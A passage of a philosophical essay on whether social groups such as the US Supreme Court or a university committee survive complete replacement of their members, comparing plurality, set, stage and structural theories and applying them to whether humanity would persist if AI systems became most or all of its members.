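# Social groups that survive the replacement of all their members, and whether humanity could survive as AI

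## How a group can outlive all its members

Social groups such as courts, clubs, armies and nations often last longer than any of their members. One example is the Supreme Court of the United States. The Federal Judicial Center's *Supreme Court of the United States* lists 116 justices with their years of service. Five took their seats in 1789, and the last of those five to leave, William Cushing, served until 1810. The Court's whole membership has been replaced several times since. For example, no justice who sat at the start of 1991 was still on the Court in 2019. Most people would still say that there has been one Supreme Court throughout. Katherine Ritchie, a philosopher who works on the nature of groups, also says in an interview on the podcast Elucidations that the Court has varied in its members and has been around since 1789.

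Whether she is right is a question in social ontology, the branch of philosophy that studies what groups, laws, money and other social things are. It is hardest to answer after complete turnover, when no member from the earlier time remains. The question also applies to humanity. If AI systems one day made up most or all of humanity, would humanity have survived, or would something else have replaced it?

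A continuing name does not show that a group has survived. "The Chief Justice" referred to John Jay in 1790 and John Marshall in 1810, two different men. Perhaps "the Supreme Court" likewise refers to different people whenever the membership changes. López de Sa uses this comparison in *The Chief Supreme Court Justice* to argue against the philosopher Gabriel Uzquiano, who holds that the Court is a thing in its own right that, unlike a set, can gain and lose members.

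### One court or two similar ones

The word "same" has two meanings here. Two new chairs from one production line are qualitatively identical, which means they are exactly alike, though they are two separate chairs. If the owner of one paints it red, it is no longer qualitatively identical to its earlier self, but it is numerically identical because it is still one and the same chair. Persistence means numerical identity over time. Lasagni (2022), in *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change*, frames the question about groups in these terms and gives the example of the Italian parliament, which went from 945 members to 600 after a referendum in 2020. The smaller parliament is qualitatively different from the larger one, which leaves open whether it is numerically the same parliament.

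Everything is numerically identical to itself and to nothing else. Numerical identity is also transitive, so if x is y and y is z, then x is z. Jansen (2007) argues in *The Diachronic Identity of Social Entities* that if two distinct groups both claim to be the same earlier group, at most one can be right. If both were identical to the earlier group, they would be identical to each other, and so not distinct.

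Jansen also separates persistence from succession. An heir is by definition someone else, and in the same way a group that directly succeeds another is a different group, even if it inherits the other's name, property and duties. People treat the German Bundestag as a new body after each election, and number each one, but they treat the United States Senate as one body that continues through its elections. A claim that some future body "carries on" humanity could therefore mean either that it would be humanity or that it would succeed humanity.

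People ordinarily speak of many groups as surviving the replacement of all their members. Jansen points out that Italy's football team won the world championship for the fourth time in 2006, although nobody from the 1934 final was playing. The count reaches four only if the same team won each time. Hanschmann (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Organized Social Groups*, makes the same point with the Chicago White Sox of 1906 and 2005. But he thinks the duo Simon & Garfunkel would not survive even one replacement, even if the new musician did everything Paul Simon used to do. The way people count groups is some evidence of what groups are, but it isn't decisive. Someone who thinks a group's name simply passes to new people would explain the counting differently.

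### Members and parts

Complete turnover concerns members, and being a member of something differs from being a part of it. If a judge is part of some larger whole, so is the judge's arm. Membership doesn't work this way. A judge belongs to a court but, as Lasagni notes, the judge's arm does not. Similarly, France is a member of the United Nations, but a French citizen is not.

Some philosophers think that a group is a whole with its members as parts. Richardson observes in *Social Groups Are Concrete Material Particulars* that they should treat being a part as necessary for membership but not sufficient, because otherwise the members' hands would count as members too. They then need to explain why the people are members but their limbs are not.

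A group can also have parts that are not members. Fine (2020), in *The Identity of Social Groups*, takes All Souls College in Oxford to consist of its fellows and its building. If all the fellows went on holiday to Corsica, the college would stay on the High Street, because the building fixes its location. On this view, the college could replace all its fellows or every stone of its building independently. The same distinction applies to machines. A court might use software to file its papers, find precedents and draft opinions, and the software might even count as part of the court without any change in who its judges are. For AI to make up humanity's membership, AI systems would have to belong to humanity as people now do, not just be part of its equipment.

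### Organized groups and feature groups

*What are social groups?* (Epstein 2017) describes Ritchie's division of social groups into two types, which it calls organized groups and feature groups. An organized group, such as a court, a team or a committee, has roles that are related to one another, and different people can fill them. Ritchie's simplest example is a club with a president, a vice-president, a treasurer, a secretary and some ordinary members. In her original account, the members choose to belong, and they share intentions as a group. A feature group consists of everyone who shares a particular feature, such as a gender or an income bracket. Its members need not have a shared aim or have chosen to belong.

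In the interview, Ritchie adds a counting test. A tournament can have twenty basketball teams, each a separate thing, much as each lamp in a shop is. Women, in that sense, are only one group, and that group is more like the kind *lamp* than like any particular lamp.

New members join an organized group by taking over roles that others have left, and they join a feature group by acquiring the feature. A feature group can therefore replace its members only if new people can acquire the feature. The group of teenagers turns over completely every seven years, but the group of people born in 1950 can only shrink, because nobody new can join it.

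The feature alone also doesn't determine when a feature group persists. Epstein imagines a property that ten people have from April to June, nobody has over the summer, and eleven people have from September to November. Knowing exactly who belonged at each moment is not enough to settle whether this was one group with a gap or two groups.

Epstein doubts the division between feature groups and organized groups. On a generous reading of "feature", courts and boards count as feature groups too, while the tests for organized groups exclude legislatures whose members work against each other. He would rather profile each kind of group separately. Fine doubts the division because sharing a feature is already a minimal structure, so groups run along a continuum from less structure to more. The two labels still serve as rough names for the clear cases at either end.

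### A committee of five

Suppose a university has a five-seat committee that awards travel grants. Its members are a, b, c, d and e. Some years later, all five have been replaced by m, n, o, p and q, with m in a's old seat, n in b's, and so on. Is this still the same committee, or has a second committee taken its place?

The description leaves out many facts, and accounts of what a group is disagree about which of them matter. The university might have replaced all five members in one afternoon, or one a year. Georg Simmel, one of the founders of sociology, considered this kind of gradual change very important. The university might also have changed the committee's duties along the way. The original five might still meet in a café every month and insist that they are the committee.

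Real committees often have rules that bear on whether they can outlive their members. Epstein describes the elected standing committees of the faculty at Tufts University. Terms are staggered, so only a fraction of the members leave each year, and the faculty elects their replacements. On his analysis, such a committee exists as long as the college does and the faculty has not disbanded it. These conditions don't require any particular person to be a member, so the committee could survive the replacement of everyone on it. But Epstein also allows for groups that have roles and an organization but whose members are essential to them and cannot be replaced. A five-person panel of this kind would end when the first member left.

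### Humanity with AI members

Humanity has been through complete turnover already. Nobody who was alive in 1850 is alive now, and hardly anyone concludes that humanity has come to an end and a lookalike has replaced it. So if there is a difficulty about AI, the loss of every earlier member cannot be the whole of it. The newcomers have always been human beings, nearly all of them children of earlier members, and AI systems would be neither. How far they would take over is a separate matter, and three cases mark out the range:

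- Case 1: humanity's members are mostly AI systems, with some human members left.
- Case 2: humanity's members are all AI systems, while human beings live on outside it.
- Case 3: humanity's members are all AI systems, and there are no human beings left.

Each description assumes that an AI system can be a member of humanity. If that is false, the cases have very different outcomes. In Case 1, a small humanity lives among a great many AI systems, so in a sense it survives. In Case 2, the human beings "outside" are humanity, and the AI systems are some other group, perhaps one that has taken over humanity's institutions. In Case 3, humanity is extinct.

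If AI systems can be members, Cases 1 and 2 still differ. In Case 1 the remaining human beings overlap with the newcomers and might teach them, admit them or refuse to do either. In Case 2 the human beings outside the group could say that they are humanity, and by Jansen's argument about identity they and the AI membership cannot both be right. Case 2 also requires that human beings can live outside humanity. This is impossible if humanity is the feature group of all human beings, but it makes sense if humanity is more like a club or a state, where people can lose their places.

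Case 3 has no rival claimant, but it raises the question of whether social things depend on human minds in particular. Jansen argues that without "sentient rational beings" there would be no laws, no universities and no Poland. He also says in the same paper that all obligations would cease with the end of human consciousness, since nobody would be left to be under them. For the past, the two conditions are much the same. They could differ in Case 3, because sentient and rational AI systems would meet the first condition but not the second. If AI systems could have obligations, however, Jansen's reason for the second condition would no longer hold.

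Philosophers writing about groups have mostly had human members in mind, and Epstein explicitly sets non-human groups aside. To judge the three cases, we therefore have to work out what general accounts of groups imply for them. There are four main accounts. On the first, a group is its members, either taken together or as parts of a single whole. Ritchie's *What are groups?* defends the second, on which a group is a structure of places with somebody in each of them. On Fine's account, a group is whatever a certain rule picks out at each time, so the committee can be one set of people in their roles today and another set in their roles later. On the fourth, a group depends on the norms that govern it and the people who recognize it, and Thomasson's *The ontology of social groups* gives norms this central role.

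## The view that a group is its members

When the travel-grant committee first meets, it has five members, a, b, c, d and e. On the first account of what a group is, the committee is just those five people. On one version of this account, it is a plurality, the philosophers' term for several things taken together without their forming any further thing. On another, it is a mereological sum (many writers say "fusion"), the single whole that has the five people as parts and includes nothing else. On a third, it is a set, the mathematical object {a, b, c, d, e}, whose elements are the five people.

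According to Pagano (2023), the great majority of philosophers in this debate think that a group is fundamentally one thing, and a minority think it is many. This disagreement matters less than one might expect to whether a group can survive complete turnover, because the simplest versions of all three ideas fail in nearly the same way.

### The case for the view

Someone who holds that a group is a plurality needs to believe only in people. If "the committee rejected the application" describes something that a, b, c, d and e did together, there is no need to suppose that the committee is a sixth thing. Hanschmann points out that this view fits methodological individualism, the practice of explaining social events by what individual people do, which is common among economists and political theorists.

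Treating a group as its members simplifies our account of what exists less than it seems to. Katherine Hawley notes in *Social Mereology* that the parties to the debate mostly agree about what exists. They all accept that there are people and sets of people, and hardly any explicitly deny that there are sums of people. They disagree about which of these things, if any, has the features we ascribe to groups, such as being noisy or having the power to award a grant.

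A better argument for the view is that people can plainly have many of those features. Hawley's example is a book group that fits into a kitchen and makes enough noise to wake the baby. It also brings its members prestige in the village and helps keep the library busy. A sum of people takes up room and makes noise, so she sees no need to explain how a book group can do both. Someone who takes the group to be an abstract thing needs a longer explanation, which Hawley thinks is possible but unnecessary if the group is a material thing. She adds that a group's features depend at least partly on its members' features, as the features of any large object depend on those of its parts.

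### Why a to e cannot become m to q

The trouble starts when the university replaces the five members with m, n, o, p and q. If a group simply is its members, the argument against survival is short:

1. At the start, the committee is a, b, c, d and e.
2. Some years later, the committee is m, n, o, p and q.
3. If the committee has persisted, the committee at the start is numerically identical to the later one.
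4. In that case, a, b, c, d and e are m, n, o, p and q.
5. But these are ten different people, so the committee has not persisted.

Lines 1 and 2 only apply the view, line 3 only uses the meaning of persistence, and line 4 follows because identity is transitive. The argument works even if m replaces a and everyone else stays, since a, b, c, d and e are not the same people as m, b, c, d and e.

A set cannot change its members. By the axiom of extensionality, a basic principle of set theory, sets are identical if and only if they have the same elements. So {a, b, c, d, e} and {m, n, o, p, q} are different sets, and neither can become the other. Costigan (2023) remarks in *The Metaphysics of Organized Groups With a Look Toward Corporate Moral Responsibility* that nobody endorses the claim that a group is just the set of its current members.

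Sums also have an extensionality principle. As Richardson states it, composite objects with all the same proper parts (parts other than the whole itself) are one object. This principle alone allows an object to gain and lose parts, so the plain version of the view adds that a sum has its parts permanently. If so, the sum of a to e can't become the sum of m to q, just as the set can't.

The plain version also makes groups last too long. A plurality exists for as long as the people in it do, so if the original five went on meeting in their café, they would still be the original committee. And m, n, o, p and q would have been a committee of sorts before the university appointed any of them.

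John Horden and Dan López de Sa, who think that groups are pluralities, offer a reply that Hanschmann discusses at length. It borrows from a puzzle by the linguist Barbara Partee. The temperature is ninety, and the temperature is rising, but ninety is not rising. The solution is that "the temperature" sometimes refers to one value and sometimes to how the values vary over time. In the same way, "the committee" would usually refer to its present members, but in "the committee used to have different members" it would refer to a series of pluralities over time.

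Hanschmann answers that surviving is unlike rising. To survive is to go on existing, so the same thing, or the same people, must exist at both times, and a series of different pluralities doesn't meet that condition. At best, he thinks, Horden and López de Sa can say that the earlier and later pluralities are groups of the same type. He seems right about persistence. Their reply explains well why people talk as if committees survive turnover, but it doesn't show that any committee does.

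### Building time into the group

Two philosophers have repaired the view by building the passage of time into the group. Suppose, for example, that the university replaces one committee member a year, so that m, n, o, p and q arrive in that order over six successive moments, t₁ to t₆.

Nikk Effingham identifies a group with a complicated set, which Costigan and Hanschmann both write out. Leaving possible worlds aside for a moment, its elements are ordered pairs, each consisting of a time and the set of people who belong to the group at that time. The committee is then:

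{⟨t₁, {a, b, c, d, e}⟩, ⟨t₂, {m, b, c, d, e}⟩, ⟨t₃, {m, n, c, d, e}⟩, ⟨t₄, {m, n, o, d, e}⟩, ⟨t₅, {m, n, o, p, e}⟩, ⟨t₆, {m, n, o, p, q}⟩}

The full set would contain a pair for every instant, with the empty set for times when the committee has no members. Its elements are these pairs, which never change. Belonging to the committee is different from being an element of this set. Person a belongs at t₁ because the set paired with t₁ contains a, and no longer belongs at t₂ because the set paired with t₂ does not. So the committee can lose a without any set losing an element.

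Effingham's full version also includes a separate record of times and members for each possible world, meaning each complete way things could have gone. In the actual world, m takes a's seat. In another, the university chooses r, and that world's record has r where the actual one has m. These separate records make it true that the committee could have had different members.

Hanschmann objects that philosophers usually take sets to be eternal. In his example, a climbing club in Santa Barbara starts with three members in 2010, grows, loses members and disbands in 2019. Any set identified with the club would still exist in 2020. According to Costigan, Effingham avoids this problem by saying that a group is located where its members are, and that it begins to exist with its first members and stops existing with its last. In support, he appeals to David Lewis and Penelope Maddy, who each found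 it natural to think that some sets are located where their elements are. Costigan notes that both later retreated from the idea, and calls Effingham's assumptions contentious. If they are false, Effingham's set still represents the club's history accurately, but it doesn't stop existing when the club does.

Isaac Wilhelm uses sums instead. In the theory that Wilhelm (2020), in *The Stage Theory of Groups*, proposes, a group is a fusion of group-stages, and each stage is a plurality of individuals at one time in one possible world. In the actual world, the committee is:

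(a, b, c, d, e at t₁) + (m, b, c, d, e at t₂) + (m, n, c, d, e at t₃) + (m, n, o, d, e at t₄) + (m, n, o, p, e at t₅) + (m, n, o, p, q at t₆)

The plus signs mean that these stages are all parts of one whole. A road can be wide in one county and narrow in the next because it has a wide stretch and a narrow one. Likewise, a is a member of the committee at t₁ but not at t₆ because the stage at t₁ includes a and the stage at t₆ doesn't. The members of a stage never change. The committee is the whole series, so it exists at both t₁ and t₆, even though the stages at those times have no members in common.

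Neither repair requires the change to be gradual. If the university had replaced all five members in one afternoon, the committee could have been the set {⟨t₁, {a, b, c, d, e}⟩, ⟨t₂, {m, n, o, p, q}⟩} or the sum of the two matching stages. Either would work as well as the longer set or sum used for gradual replacement.

A gap between the old members and the new ones is more awkward for this view. Suppose that a to e all retire in June and m to q start in September. Costigan thinks that a group can exist with no members. He imagines all nine justices of the US Supreme Court retiring before anyone has replaced them, and says the Court would still exist, as the office of President still existed between Kennedy's death and Johnson's swearing-in. On Effingham's theory, the committee stops existing in June and comes back in September, a result he accepts. Wilhelm could say that the committee has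 an empty stage over the summer, but Costigan objects that nothing would then distinguish a committee with an empty stage from one that has no stage and so doesn't exist.

In the later paper *Pluralities, Counterparts, and Groups*, Wilhelm tries a view closer to the plain one, on which a group is a plurality at a single time. The committee at t₁ and the committee at t₆ are then strictly two groups. "The committee once had a on it" is true today because an earlier group that included a is a counterpart of the present one. A counterpart is a group at another time that is at least as similar to the present group as any other group at that time, and what counts as similar varies with context. This view gets many ordinary sentences right, but it does so without any one thing that exists at both times. In Jansen's terms, it is closer to succession than to persistence.

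### Any series of people is a group

If a group can be a series of stages, even a few people and moments allow an enormous number of series. With the ten people a to e and m to q, there are 1,023 ways to choose at least one person at each moment, so the six moments t₁ to t₆ allow more than a quintillion series. One is the travel-grant committee. Another has a to e at all six moments and matches the gatherings in the café. Another has a to e for three years and then only p. Effingham's set theory provides a set for each series, and if every collection of stages has a sum, as Wilhelm assumes, each series has a sum too.

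Wilhelm welcomes a result like this. In his later paper, the Supreme Court justices and the cheerios in his cereal bowl together form a group, as do a certain trout and a certain turkey. He calls this "a feature", since almost any collection can strike people as a group in the right context, and he sees no boundary in the world that separates the collections that strike people this way from the rest. He also rejects what Ritchie calls the Goldilocks Constraint, which requires a theory of social groups to include the groups that common sense and explanation call for without including too many others. He argues that some groups, including groups of people with certain mental disabilities, existed even when people failed to see them as either common-sense or explanatory.

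Wilhelm's examples of overlooked groups show that people can miss a real group, but not that every collection is a group in the same sense. People with a disability whom others overlooked had something in common that helped explain how others treated them. The justices and the cheerios have nothing like that in common.

Even if Wilhelm is right, his abundance of groups leaves open which of the quintillion series is the committee. The answer obviously depends on what happened at the university, where somebody appointed m to the seat that a had left. But appointments are not part of the set or the sum. Effingham's set is like a membership register, and whoever compiles a register must already know who the members are. Hawley, who also prefers a view with vast numbers of overlapping groups, says that natural facts, together with our interests and conventions, settle which of them we talk about,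 and that a group's name will often fail to pick out exactly one. That is reasonable, but it means that interests and conventions now distinguish the committee from the people in the café.

### Whether people can be parts of a group

The discussion of sums so far has assumed that people can be parts of a group. This idea was popular in the 1970s. According to Hawley, it almost vanished from philosophy for two decades after David-Hillel Ruben attacked it in a 1983 paper, *Social Wholes and Parts*. She tries to revive it in her own paper.

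One of Ruben's objections is that if the justices are parts of the Supreme Court, so are their arms. Hawley accepts this, and says that "eighteen" is a better answer than "none" to the question of how many arms are parts of the Court. The arms still aren't members, since they have no vote. Her opponents expect a theory of what groups are to explain why the justices are members and their arms aren't, but she thinks this is a job for constitutional lawyers, just as it is a physiologist's job to say which parts of a dog are its organs.

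Hawley's best example is the Institute of Philosophy in London, which admits both individual philosophers and whole university departments, so some of its members are not human beings. A professor in one of these departments is part of the Institute, because the department is part of it, but isn't thereby a member. The Institute's rules decide this, and they could have been different. Hawley also mentions Effingham's suggestion that an animal mascot might be a member of a sports team. If she is right, nothing in the idea of being a part prevents an AI system from being a member of a group. It depends on the group's own rules, and humanity, unlike the Institute, has no published rules of membership.

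Ruben also objected that organizations are not always where their people are. When the staff of the International Red Cross go home at night, its headquarters stays where it is, and the organization isn't located in their homes. Hawley compares this with the way a person can be liable for tax in one country while in another. There is only one person, who has a legal relation to a country they are not in. In the same way, a group could be where its people are and have official relations to other places.

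For groups that seem to include buildings and equipment, Hawley distinguishes the sum of the people from the sum of the people, buildings and equipment. The word "university" might refer to either. She adds that a group might begin with only people and later include things that are not persons. AI systems could enter a group in this way, though not necessarily as members.

Hawley writes that many groups change their members, and that groups with formal rules typically provide for this. She declines to assume mereological essentialism, the doctrine that a thing has its parts essentially. When she calls her view mereological, she means only that belonging to a group involves being a part of it. A group can replace parts of this kind, just as an organism replaces its cells. Lasagni nevertheless classes her with philosophers who think that a group has its members essentially and persists only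 while they stay the same. In a footnote Lasagni makes exceptions for Effingham and Wilhelm, but not for Hawley.

On Hawley's view, then, the committee could in principle pass from a to e to m to q, but she doesn't give a condition for when it has. She leaves this to the general debate about how material things persist, and says that different answers will suit different tastes. She herself prefers four-dimensionalism, the view that a thing is spread out over time as well as space and has earlier and later parts. She doesn't argue for this in the paper, but it would make her committee much like Wilhelm's sum of stages.

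### Two clubs with the same members

Suppose a chess club and a nature club have exactly the same members. If each club is the sum of its members, then by extensionality they are one club. But the chess club meets on Mondays and the nature club doesn't, and one thing cannot both meet and not meet on Mondays. So, according to this objection, there are two clubs, and at least one is not the sum of its members. Ruben's example was a family and a theatrical troupe with the same members, and later writers have used committees and courts.

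Hawley replies that there is one group with two roles. During his last year as London's mayor, Boris Johnson also represented Uxbridge in Parliament, and he was one person even though the two posts had different powers. She offers two possible explanations of why only the chess club seems to meet on Mondays. "Meets on Mondays" may be short for "meets as the chess club on Mondays", which is true of the group, while "meets as the nature club on Mondays" is false of it. Or it may be true that the nature club meets on Mondays, but misleading to say so, because it suggests that the members will be looking at birds.

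Richardson also thinks that groups are material things, but he doesn't think these explanations succeed. His main example is a Supreme Court whose justices also make up a special committee on judicial ethics. The Court seems to have more powers than the committee, but if they are one group, this is false, because nothing can have more powers than itself. Calling it misleading to deny that the Court has more powers doesn't remove the impression that it does. He also doubts that a good theory of language would give every verb we use of groups a hidden "as such-and-such".

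Richardson's own explanation is psychological. One group can be subject to two sets of social norms, as a student athlete is subject to the norms for students and those for athletes. When the norms conflict, people treat one set as dominant and judge sentences by it. While the justices are hearing an ordinary case, the Court's norms dominate, so "the special committee is in session" sounds wrong. In support, he argues that if the justices beat some members of Congress at football, it sounds just as good to say that the special committee won as that the Court did, because neither set of norms has anything to do with football. He also describes people who regularly hike together and at other times study together, but have no club name for either activity. An observer could learn to expect trail shoes on one occasion and laptops on the other, so language can't be the whole explanation.

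The football case is good evidence that norms affect how these sentences sound. But someone who believes there are two groups can accept this and still say that people keep the two sets of norms apart because there are two groups. Richardson acknowledges in a footnote that a referee saw a possible impasse here. He believes that the independence of groups from norms favors his view, but someone who thinks that norms define groups will not accept that groups are independent of them.

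The objection is harder to answer when the members change. Suppose the chess club replaces all its members with new students, while the nature club keeps the old ones. If the two clubs were originally the same thing, and both have persisted, that thing is now both the new students and the old members, which is impossible. Richardson's account of how people think about norms doesn't help, because the problem is about the clubs themselves, not how sentences sound.

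Effingham and Wilhelm have a better answer. On their theories, the two clubs were never one group. They had the same members for a year and different members afterwards, so they are different sets, or different sums that share some stages. Two clubs that always have the same members are still distinct if somebody could have joined one without joining the other, because their members then differ in some other possible world. Costigan suspects that two groups with the same members at every time and in every possible world would probably be one group.

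### What follows for humanity

On the plain version of the view, humanity is the sum, set or plurality of its present members. Humanity then fails to persist in Cases 1, 2 and 3, but the reason is not specific to AI. Any change in membership ends humanity, whether the new member is a baby or an AI system, and so does any death. Since all of humanity's members have been replaced before, the plain version implies that humanity has already failed to survive. Anyone who thinks that humanity has lasted through ordinary births and deaths must therefore reject the plain version, whatever they think about AI.

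The repaired versions handle human succession easily. Humanity can be a series with the people of 1850 at one stage and the people of today at another. They also allow a later stage to consist entirely of AI systems. Wilhelm's groups can include a trout, so there is no rule against members that are not human. But for each case there are at least two series that have been alike up to now and differ later on:

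| | Later members, if the series takes in AI systems | Later members, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Many AI systems and some human beings | Only those human beings |
| Case 2 | AI systems | The human beings living elsewhere |
| Case 3 | AI systems | Nobody, so the series has ended |

On both Effingham's theory and Wilhelm's, all of these series exist. So something that now has us as members would go on existing in Case 3, but this is not very interesting, because there is also a series that has us as members now and only pigeons later. The repaired theories don't determine which series is humanity.

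Past use of the word "humanity" may not settle which series it names either. Until now both kinds of series have had the same members, so nobody has needed to choose between them when talking about humanity. If Hawley is right that such names often fail to pick out exactly one group, "humanity" may not yet refer to one rather than the other. Someone could reply that the word has always meant human beings, which would pick out the series in the right-hand column. But that is a claim about what kind of group humanity is, and it doesn't follow from identifying groups with sets or with sums of stages.

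Wilhelm's later theory replaces the choice of a series with a choice about similarity. In Case 2, the group most like today's humanity is the human beings living elsewhere if we compare ancestry and bodily form, but it may be the AI systems if we compare language, knowledge and institutions. In Case 3 there are no human beings left, and the most similar group by ancestry might be the chimpanzees, if there still are any. Taken literally, Wilhelm's definition would make them humanity's counterpart in that context, because it requires only that no other group be more similar. But he allows, in an example about courts, that there may be no group similar enough to count. He leaves it to the context how similar a group must be, and in what respects.

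## The view that a group is a structure with places to fill

In *The Chief Supreme Court Justice*, López de Sa uses an example to introduce Gabriel Uzquiano's argument that the US Supreme Court is not identical to its justices. The Court decided *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, and Stephen Breyer joined it in 1994. If the Court were the nine justices who included Breyer, it could not have decided *Roe*, because those nine people decided nothing together in 1973.

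If "the Supreme Court" refers to different people at different times, as "the Chief Justice" does, the example is harmless. Uzquiano therefore looks for a conflict at a single moment. His case is the special committee on judicial ethics that Richardson also discusses. The Senate appoints all the justices to it, and nobody else ever joins. If "the Supreme Court" refers only to the present justices, the committee and the Court are now one thing. Uzquiano then reasons as follows:

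1. The Senate assembled the Special Committee.
2. The Special Committee is the Supreme Court.
3. So the Senate assembled the Supreme Court.
4. No committee that the Senate assembled has the power to interpret the constitution.
5. So the Supreme Court does not have the power to interpret the constitution.

Lines 1 and 4 are true in the story, but lines 3 and 5 are false, so Uzquiano rejects line 2.

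López de Sa replies that the same reasoning would lead to an absurd conclusion about a single person. Suppose the Special Committee elects the Chief Justice as its head, so that one person holds both posts. By the same steps, the committee elected the Chief Justice, nobody whom the committee elects presides over the impeachment trials of presidents, and so the Chief Justice doesn't preside over them. This conclusion is false, but nobody infers that the Chief Justice is a separate being from the person in the post, made up of everyone who has held it.

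He is right that the five lines don't settle the matter, since similar sentences mislead us about posts that one person obviously holds. But the comparison with such posts is weaker for turnover than for powers. When John Roberts became the seventeenth Chief Justice in 2005, nobody thought that he and the previous sixteen were the same judge, but most people think that there has been only one Court. When lawyers speak of "the Warren Court" and "the Roberts Court", they usually mean periods in the history of one institution. This way of counting is a reason to look for something that could last while the justices come and go.

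### Places and the relations between them

Uzquiano takes groups to be a basic kind of thing. Ritchie thinks a theory is better if it explains what a group consists of, and in 2013 she proposed that a group is the realization of a structure. A structure consists of places, which she calls nodes, and the relations between them. On a baseball team, for example, the pitcher throws the ball to the catcher, who returns it. To be the pitcher is to stand in many such relations, both to teammates and to people outside the team, such as an opposing batter.

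People realize a structure when each of them fills at least one place, every place has somebody in it, and they all stand in the relations that their places require. The group exists as long as some people, not necessarily the same ones, do this. The group is distinct from its structure, since thousands of baseball teams share a single structure.

This definition mentions no particular people. Suppose that in the travel-grant committee a is the chair, b is the secretary and c, d and e are ordinary members. When m takes over from a, m calls the meetings, b takes the minutes for m, and the university pays the grants that m signs. So m is now a member and a is not. The university goes on replacing members until q takes over from e. None of the original five is left, but people have filled all the places throughout, so on Ritchie's account the committee has persisted.

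The account also explains why the five people in the café are not the committee. They might keep their old roles, with a in the chair and b taking minutes, and so stand in the same relations to one another as before. But no applicant writes to them, and the university pays nothing on their instructions. Relations to outsiders are part of the structure, so the people in the café realize a different one. This gives Ritchie's account a reason to prefer the series of people whom the university appointed, which the series theories of Effingham and Wilhelm lacked. On Ritchie's account, the chess club and the nature club are also two clubs even when they have the same members, because the members stand in different relations in each.

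Ritchie requires every place to have somebody in it. Taken literally, this implies that there was no Supreme Court for 26 days in 2005, between Chief Justice William Rehnquist's death on 3 September and Roberts taking office on 29 September. Ritchie can avoid this in two ways. She allows several people to share a place, so if all the associate justices share one, the loss of one of them leaves no gap. She also allows one person to fill two places, as when a club's secretary is also its treasurer. Federal law passes a dead Chief Justice's duties to the most senior associate justice, so John Paul Stevens could count as filling both places that September. But if all nine justices died at once, on her view the Court would stop existing until new justices arrived. Costigan would not accept this, because he thinks that the Court could exist with no members.

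Sudden replacement raises another difficulty. On Ritchie's view, the members of a group are the people who fill its places and stand in the right relations to the others who fill places in it. If the university replaces one person a year, m qualifies by standing in those relations to b, c, d and e, who are already members. If it replaces all five in one afternoon, m to q can stand in those relations only to one another, and they would do so equally in a new committee with the same design. So something outside those relations must make them this committee, such as the university's having appointed them to these seats.

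### From a fixed structure to a changing one

In the 2013 account, a group can change its members but must keep its structure. This gives groups a new way to end, because real groups reorganize. Lasagni mentions companies whose shareholders redistribute their shares, a police department that takes on more responsibilities and a family that has another child. If the structure must stay exactly the same, each of these changes ends one group and starts another that resembles it.

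Even on the 2013 account, a club with one treasurer could appoint a second without changing its structure, if the place of treasurer allows more than one occupant. But Ritchie left open how finely to distinguish structures. In baseball, the catcher returns the ball to the pitcher more often than the shortstop does, and she suggests that one way to record this is to weight the relation, perhaps 0.8 for the catcher and 0.4 for the shortstop. If a small change in those weights made a new structure, a team might not survive a change of tactics. She also suggests that "the structure" of a group is really a loosely bounded class of similar structures. Small changes would then be harmless, but a committee that abolished its chair might still not survive.

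Ritchie later gave up the requirement. Lasagni reports that Ritchie (2020), in *Social Structures and the Ontology of Social Groups*, allows groups to survive changes in their structure as well as in their members. Ritchie suggests that a group's causal origin plausibly matters to whether it persists, and that the intentions of its members and of outsiders with authority over it might matter too. She expects other conditions to vary widely between types of group and offers no general rule.

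Ritchie's later account also covers more groups, because it applies to gender and racial groups as well as to teams and committees. A structure is now a network of relations that depends on social factors, such as practices, beliefs, agreements and laws. It may depend on them because we must mention them to define it, because it couldn't exist without them, or because they ground it, which means that it exists in virtue of them.

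Ritchie's *Finding Social Groups in Networks of Relations* illustrates the wider idea with economic classes. The middle class occupies a position in a network. Its members have more buying power than the working class and less than the upper class, and other people expect them to do certain things, such as go to university. Millions of people share this one position. Because the position isn't defined by who holds it, the middle class could presumably survive the replacement of all its members, much as a court can, although it has no offices and holds no meetings. So humanity might have a structure in Ritchie's later sense even if it has none of a club's organization, though that depends on what kind of group humanity is.

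If a group's structure can change, we can no longer use sameness of structure to test whether the group persists, so we need to know which changes it can survive. Fine, who also objects to requiring a fixed structure, lets a rule determine both the structure and the members at each time. Lasagni keeps Ritchie's framework and looks for the answer in the facts that ground the structure.

### Who or what may fill a place

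Lasagni borrows a distinction from Kathrin Koslicki, a philosopher who works on the structure of objects in general. Koslicki thinks that a structure constrains both what type of thing may fill each of its places and how the occupants are arranged. A water molecule, for example, must contain two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, and each hydrogen atom must be bonded to the oxygen atom.

A constraint on type, or occupant condition, limits who or what may fill a place. For the travel-grant committee, the condition might be that every member has a post at the university. Some conditions mention human beings explicitly. Delaware's corporation law requires every director of a company to be a natural person, the legal term for a human being. The UK's Companies Act 2006, as originally passed, required only one director to be a natural person, so companies could fill the other seats on the board.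 In Lasagni's version of Ritchie's account, both individuals and groups can fill the places in an organized group, which fits the British rule.

There may also be unwritten conditions on who can fill a place. The US Constitution requires a president to be a natural-born citizen and at least 35 years old, but it sets no age, citizenship or legal training requirement for Supreme Court justices, and doesn't even state that they must be human. This doesn't show that a non-human would be eligible, because the framers had no reason to mention species, and Lasagni allows beliefs and habits, as well as charters and contracts, to ground a structure. A condition that everyone has always taken for granted could therefore be real, but it is hard to distinguish from a mere regularity. All the justices so far have been human, but until 1967 all of them were also white, and nobody now thinks that being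 white was ever a condition of being a justice.

Constraints on arrangement can also exclude candidates. In a committee that follows *Robert's Rules of Order*, a widely used manual for running meetings, members must be able to second motions that other members propose. A portrait of the founder can't do that, even if the charter gives it a seat. So even if a structure had no explicit conditions on its occupants, they would still need the abilities that its relations require.

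An occupant condition can also end a group whose organization is in good order. The Grand Army of the Republic, a veterans' association, had local posts, state departments and a national commander, but only people who had served in the Union forces in the American Civil War could join. It ended in 1956, when its last member, Albert Woolson, died. The Sons of Union Veterans of the Civil War became its legal successor. In Jansen's terms this is succession rather than persistence, although the successors were the members' descendants.

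### A band that needs its singer

The philosopher John Greenwood doubts the common view that groups survive changes of membership because they keep their structure or function, and he offers two counterexamples. He also considers two responses to a natural objection and finds that neither makes the common view a metaphysical truth. Lasagni reads him as arguing that structuralists overlook groups that seem to need to keep the same members.

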